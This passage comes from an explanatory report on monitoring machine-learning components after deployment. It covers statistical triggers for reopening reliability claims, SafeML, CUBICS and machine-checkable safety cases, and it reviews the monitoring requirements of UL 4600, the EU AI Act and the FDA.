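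More data makes the compromise easier. With 10,000 independent encounters a month, a threshold of 11% would cause a false alarm in fewer than 1% of years and would almost always detect a rise to 12% in the first month. Encounters during the same storm are not independent, though, so a fleet may need many more than 10,000 for this precision. The team also has to decide whether the assumption applies to each month or to the year as a whole, because one wet November would violate a monthly assumption but perhaps not a yearly one.

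The interim restriction should bring the failure probability back within the bound. When heavy rain makes up 20% of encounters, handing half of the rain encounters to a human driver reduces rain to 11.1% of the encounters the detector still handles, and the failure probability to exactly 0.001. Handing over all of the rain encounters reduces the failure probability to 0.0005.

The evidence needed to restore the claim depends on whether the increase in rain lasts. If the share of rain falls back to 10%, the original evidence covers the conditions of use again. If it stays at 20%, the team has to show that the detector's failure probability in heavy rain is at most 0.003. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 998 randomly chosen encounters in heavy rain without a failure. The existing detector may pass if 0.005 was only a cautious upper bound from a small test. If 0.005 is its true failure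 probability, it has less than a 1% chance of passing, and the team has to improve it. A retrained detector is a different model, so the team would also have to renew the evidence for clear weather.

Organizations often neglect the last step. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a talk by Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI. He urged hospitals to settle who has authority over an AI device before they use it. The article distinguishes between overriding the device immediately, suspending it across a unit, and returning it to use. It recommends drills and incident reviews to test whether the protocol works. Schabacker also questioned the value of a nominal human check, since a clinician who glances at an X-ray may not catch the device's mistakes. An interim restriction that relies on human review therefore needs evidence that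 reviewers catch those mistakes.

### Why the absence of an alarm is weak evidence

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a claim is already false when monitoring begins. Half of this risk comes from changes that the monitor detects in 90% of months, such as more rain, and half from changes it cannot detect, such as darker raincoats. The false alarm rate is 5% a month, and the months are independent.

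After one month without an alarm, the chance that the claim is false falls from 10% to 5.8%. After a year it is 5.3%, and running the monitor for longer doesn't reduce it further. The lack of alarms makes detectable changes very unlikely, but it isn't evidence against undetectable ones, which don't affect how often the monitor raises an alarm. Labelled encounters without a failure would continue to reduce the chance that the claim is false.

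The real figures are usually unknown, because a team can't say how likely it is to face a change that its monitor would miss. The monitor may also be broken and never raise an alarm, so the team should regularly test the whole system with recorded data that contain a known shift.

Monitoring data can still directly support an individual assumption. If 10% of 10,000 independent encounters took place in heavy rain, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is 9.4% to 10.6%. This is good evidence of how often encounters happen in heavy rain, and much more informative than a record showing only that no alarm occurred, but it provides no evidence of how often the detector fails in rain.

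### SafeML's distance thresholds

SafeML, which Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses distances between distributions to decide whether a system should rely on its classifier. It collects a buffer of deployment inputs and compares each feature's cumulative distribution in the buffer and in the training data, using measures such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Wasserstein distances. If the distance is small, the system uses the classifier's output. If it is slightly too large, the system collects more data, and if it is much too large, a human operator can take over.

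The original method left users to choose the buffer size and the threshold. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) propose a procedure for choosing both. A power analysis gives the number of samples needed to distinguish two distributions. The starting threshold is the typical distance between misclassified test cases and a sample of the training data. The team then raises the threshold in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation and checks how the rates of correct and false alarms change.

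They tested the procedure in CARLA, a driving simulator, with classifiers trained on drives by safe, moderate and dangerous drivers. The power analysis called for 91 samples. They increased this by 30% and used batches of 120, or four seconds of driving at 30 frames per second. Successive frames are very similar, so 120 frames probably contain much less information than the power analysis assumes.

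The test was also easy. An alarm counted as correct if the classifier was wrong on all 120 frames in the batch, and as false if it was right on 80% of them. Farhad and colleagues found suitable thresholds for moderate drivers with every distance measure except Kolmogorov-Smirnov, but the balance of correct and false alarms was much worse for dangerous drivers. A perfect result would have shown only that SafeML can distinguish 0% accuracy from 80%, whereas a change of a tenth of a percentage point can make a claim with a bound of 0.1% fail.

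A second test used photographs of German traffic signs. The network was 99.73% accurate, which left too few errors to study, so Farhad and colleagues treated one class of sign as outside the network's scope. Accuracy fell to 97.5%, and most of the errors were signs of that class. The misclassified signs were clearly further from the training data than the correctly classified ones, but Farhad and colleagues had used the labels to separate the two groups. In deployment, the two groups would arrive mixed, and a batch with 2.5% errors would consist almost entirely of familiar signs.

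Farhad and colleagues describe SafeML as a possible building block of a safety argument, which would also need other measures chosen for the application.

### SafeML in a Bayesian network

A distance above the threshold does not show how dangerous the situation is. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) combines SafeML's result with other information about a vehicle in a *Bayesian network*, which links variables through conditional probabilities. Its example is platooning, in which automated vehicles closely follow a human-driven one.

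A neural network classifies the image of each speed limit sign. SafeML compares the image's pixel values with those of the training images for the predicted class, separately for red, green and blue. It flags the image as unfamiliar if the smallest of the three p-values is below 0.01. The Bayesian network combines this flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors to calculate the probabilities of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". If "critical ML failure" is the most probable state, the vehicle stops relying on the sign and switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

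For a vehicle within the speed limit and at a safe distance, the flag lowers the probability of "fully safe" from 42% to 2% and raises the probability of "critical ML failure" from 4% to 54%. Without SafeML, a vehicle could misread a sign, exceed the real limit, and still end up in the "fully safe" state.

The evidence that SafeML flags the right images is much weaker. Arshadizadeh and colleagues report ten simulated cases with SafeML, chosen mainly from signs the network had misread. SafeML flagged eight of them, including two the network had read correctly. The results table lists the two unflagged signs as read correctly too, but the text describes them as misread. If the text is right, SafeML missed two errors and flagged both of the correctly read signs.

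The paper gives no false alarm rate on ordinary signs. Three tests at the 1% level should flag between 1% and 3% of familiar images. The true rate could be much higher, because the brightness and colours of a single photograph rarely match the pixel distribution of a whole class. Arshadizadeh and colleagues argue that an unnecessary fallback does no harm, but that would be less convincing if it happened every few minutes.

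Each flag concerns one image, so it can briefly restrict the vehicle without reopening the reliability claim. A team could reopen the claim when the share of flagged images exceeds a threshold, but the team would first need to know the normal share.

### Safety arguments with machine-checkable evidence

Once an alarm has reopened a claim, someone has to find out which parts of the safety case are affected. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) partly automate this search in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*. Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that uses a camera for emergency braking. A vehicle that is safe in one factory may be unsafe in another with narrower corridors or faster traffic.

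They represent the safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence and assumptions at the ends of the branches. Where possible, each piece of evidence is a measurable quantity or a logical formula, so a computer can check whether it still holds. Each piece of evidence also has tags, such as "braking distance" or "false positive". When something changes, an engineer searches for the relevant tags, and the software highlights the evidence that is no longer valid.

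One branch contains the claim that braking for a nonexistent object is a nuisance but not a danger. According to the corresponding formula, the vehicle behind will not hit the stopping vehicle if it keeps a gap of at least its own maximum braking distance. If the factory introduces heavier vehicles with a longer braking distance, engineers can update that distance and check whether the required gap still exists. An accuracy estimate would not reveal that the gap had become too short, because the camera system would make the same mistakes as before.

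Cheng and colleagues list possible reasons to start such a review, including incident reports, new regulations, changes to the factory, near-collisions, and alarms about unfamiliar inputs. They distinguish three levels of response. If all the evidence is still valid, engineers only update the stored numbers, as when a higher camera frame rate shortens the distance the vehicle travels before it brakes. If some evidence has become invalid, they try to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. If the change does not fit the structure of the argument, people have to rewrite the argument.

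Cheng and colleagues built a prototype but do not report how many affected claims it finds or misses. The method also depends on the stored numbers being up to date. If nobody records the new braking distance, the check will still pass even though the formula no longer holds in the factory. Because the safety argument may also have gaps, Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating some of the original tests even when every formula still holds.

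Other proposals apply the same idea to the model itself. Dong and colleagues suggest continuously estimating the key parameters of their reliability model, including the operational profile. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each learned component a contract that lists the conditions under which it should work, such as sensor quality and weather. When those conditions no longer hold, the component should output "unknown" or "degraded" instead of an ordinary prediction. The paper is a research agenda and does not test the proposal.

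### CUBICS and separate guarantees for each situation

The rain example needs a failure probability for each kind of weather. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, present a method that keeps these probabilities up to date. They divide the conditions of use into situations, such as "rain, low wind, night", and count the model's successes and failures in each one. With r successes and s failures, and no strong prior opinion, the estimated success probability is

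(r + 1)/(r + s + 2),

and the uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2), which shrinks from 1 towards 0 as evidence accumulates. CUBICS then weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs, as in the rain example, and carries the uncertainty through to the overall result.

The method can also use cases where the situation is unclear. If there is an 80% chance that it was raining when the model failed, CUBICS adds 0.8 failures to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

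Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 cases in eight situations with known failure probabilities. The estimates converged on the correct values and remained more uncertain for rare situations. The simulation confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions are true, including the assumption that the situation is always known.

They then applied CUBICS to a recent object detector on 10,000 labelled road photographs from the BDD100K collection. The table shows how many people the detector found.

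| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall figure does not show the poor result in fog or how little evidence there is, because 22 people are compatible with a true share between about 10% and 44%. CUBICS gives the same overall estimate of 65.3%, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty, because it accounts for the situations with little data. Herd and colleagues did not test whether this larger uncertainty is the right size. The detector is also far less reliable than a safety claim would require, so the experiment does not show how the method would work at failure probabilities near 0.1%.

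A situation can have too little data to support any conclusion. The photographs contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS estimates a success probability of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, which is a more sensible basis for action than the measured success rate of zero. Herd and colleagues recommend testing such situations further, or restricting use until there is more evidence.

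CUBICS needs labels to count successes and failures, but a team can often measure how common each situation is without labels, as in the rain example. If fog becomes more common, the overall estimate changes immediately, and the team can see that the new estimate relies heavily on 22 people.

The counts adjust slowly when the model's performance changes within a situation, because old cases weigh as much as new ones. Suppose a detector has failed in 0.5% of 5,000 rainy encounters and then starts to fail in 2%. After another 1,000 encounters, the estimate is only about 0.8%. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose giving less weight to older evidence in future versions.

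The number of situations also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, which would average 24 people each in the road photographs. Mistakes in identifying the situation can make the estimates too optimistic. Herd and colleagues found that moving even a small number of results from clear days to foggy dawns noticeably raised the estimate for fog. CUBICS also gives no warning about situations that nobody thought to include.

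### What standards and regulators ask for

AMLAS, the method of Hawkins and colleagues, provides much of the information needed to define a trigger. It requires a team to document the operating environment and the safety requirements for the machine learning component. The acceptable level of risk comes from the safety analysis of the whole system. For a cancer screening system, the documents must specify which types and configurations of X-ray machine are allowed, so a monitor can check for others. Another example is a model that predicts deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. Its performance is highly sensitive to the hospital's admission criteria, which vary with the number of free beds. A hospital could monitor those criteria directly, without waiting for a drift test on patient data.

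UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, comes closest to the triggers described above. It calls for a safety case with safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, tied to particular claims. A reading beyond the threshold is evidence that the claim may be false. Developers choose the indicators and thresholds themselves. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and extends the safety argument to the period after deployment.

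Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up and document a post-market monitoring system. This system must actively collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that the provider can evaluate whether it still complies with the law. The technical documentation must include a monitoring plan. The article does not prescribe a statistical test, a false alarm rate or a minimum number of labels, so providers could meet the requirement with methods of very different quality.

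The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has so far mostly asked questions about monitoring AI medical devices. It invited public comments on the subject on 30 September 2025 (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asks what triggers additional assessments and more intensive evaluation, and how organizations define and respond to worse performance. The agency was particularly interested in methods already in large-scale clinical use. The document states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. It also treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing, although a monitor of inputs can detect some of these changes and not others.

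In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which covers monitoring after approval, among other topics. The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The University of Maryland's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* announces joint research with the FDA on assessing the reliability of such devices before and after deployment.

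On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. According to a Taiwanese news report, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026), hospitals across the US will be invited to provide 12 months of operating data, and ECRI will test selected devices in its own laboratory. A public dashboard should help regulators, manufacturers and hospitals notice problems early. The FDA has authorized more than 1,600 devices with AI functions, so the laboratory tests will leave many untested. A hospital whose patients or equipment differ from those in the shared data would still need its own triggers.
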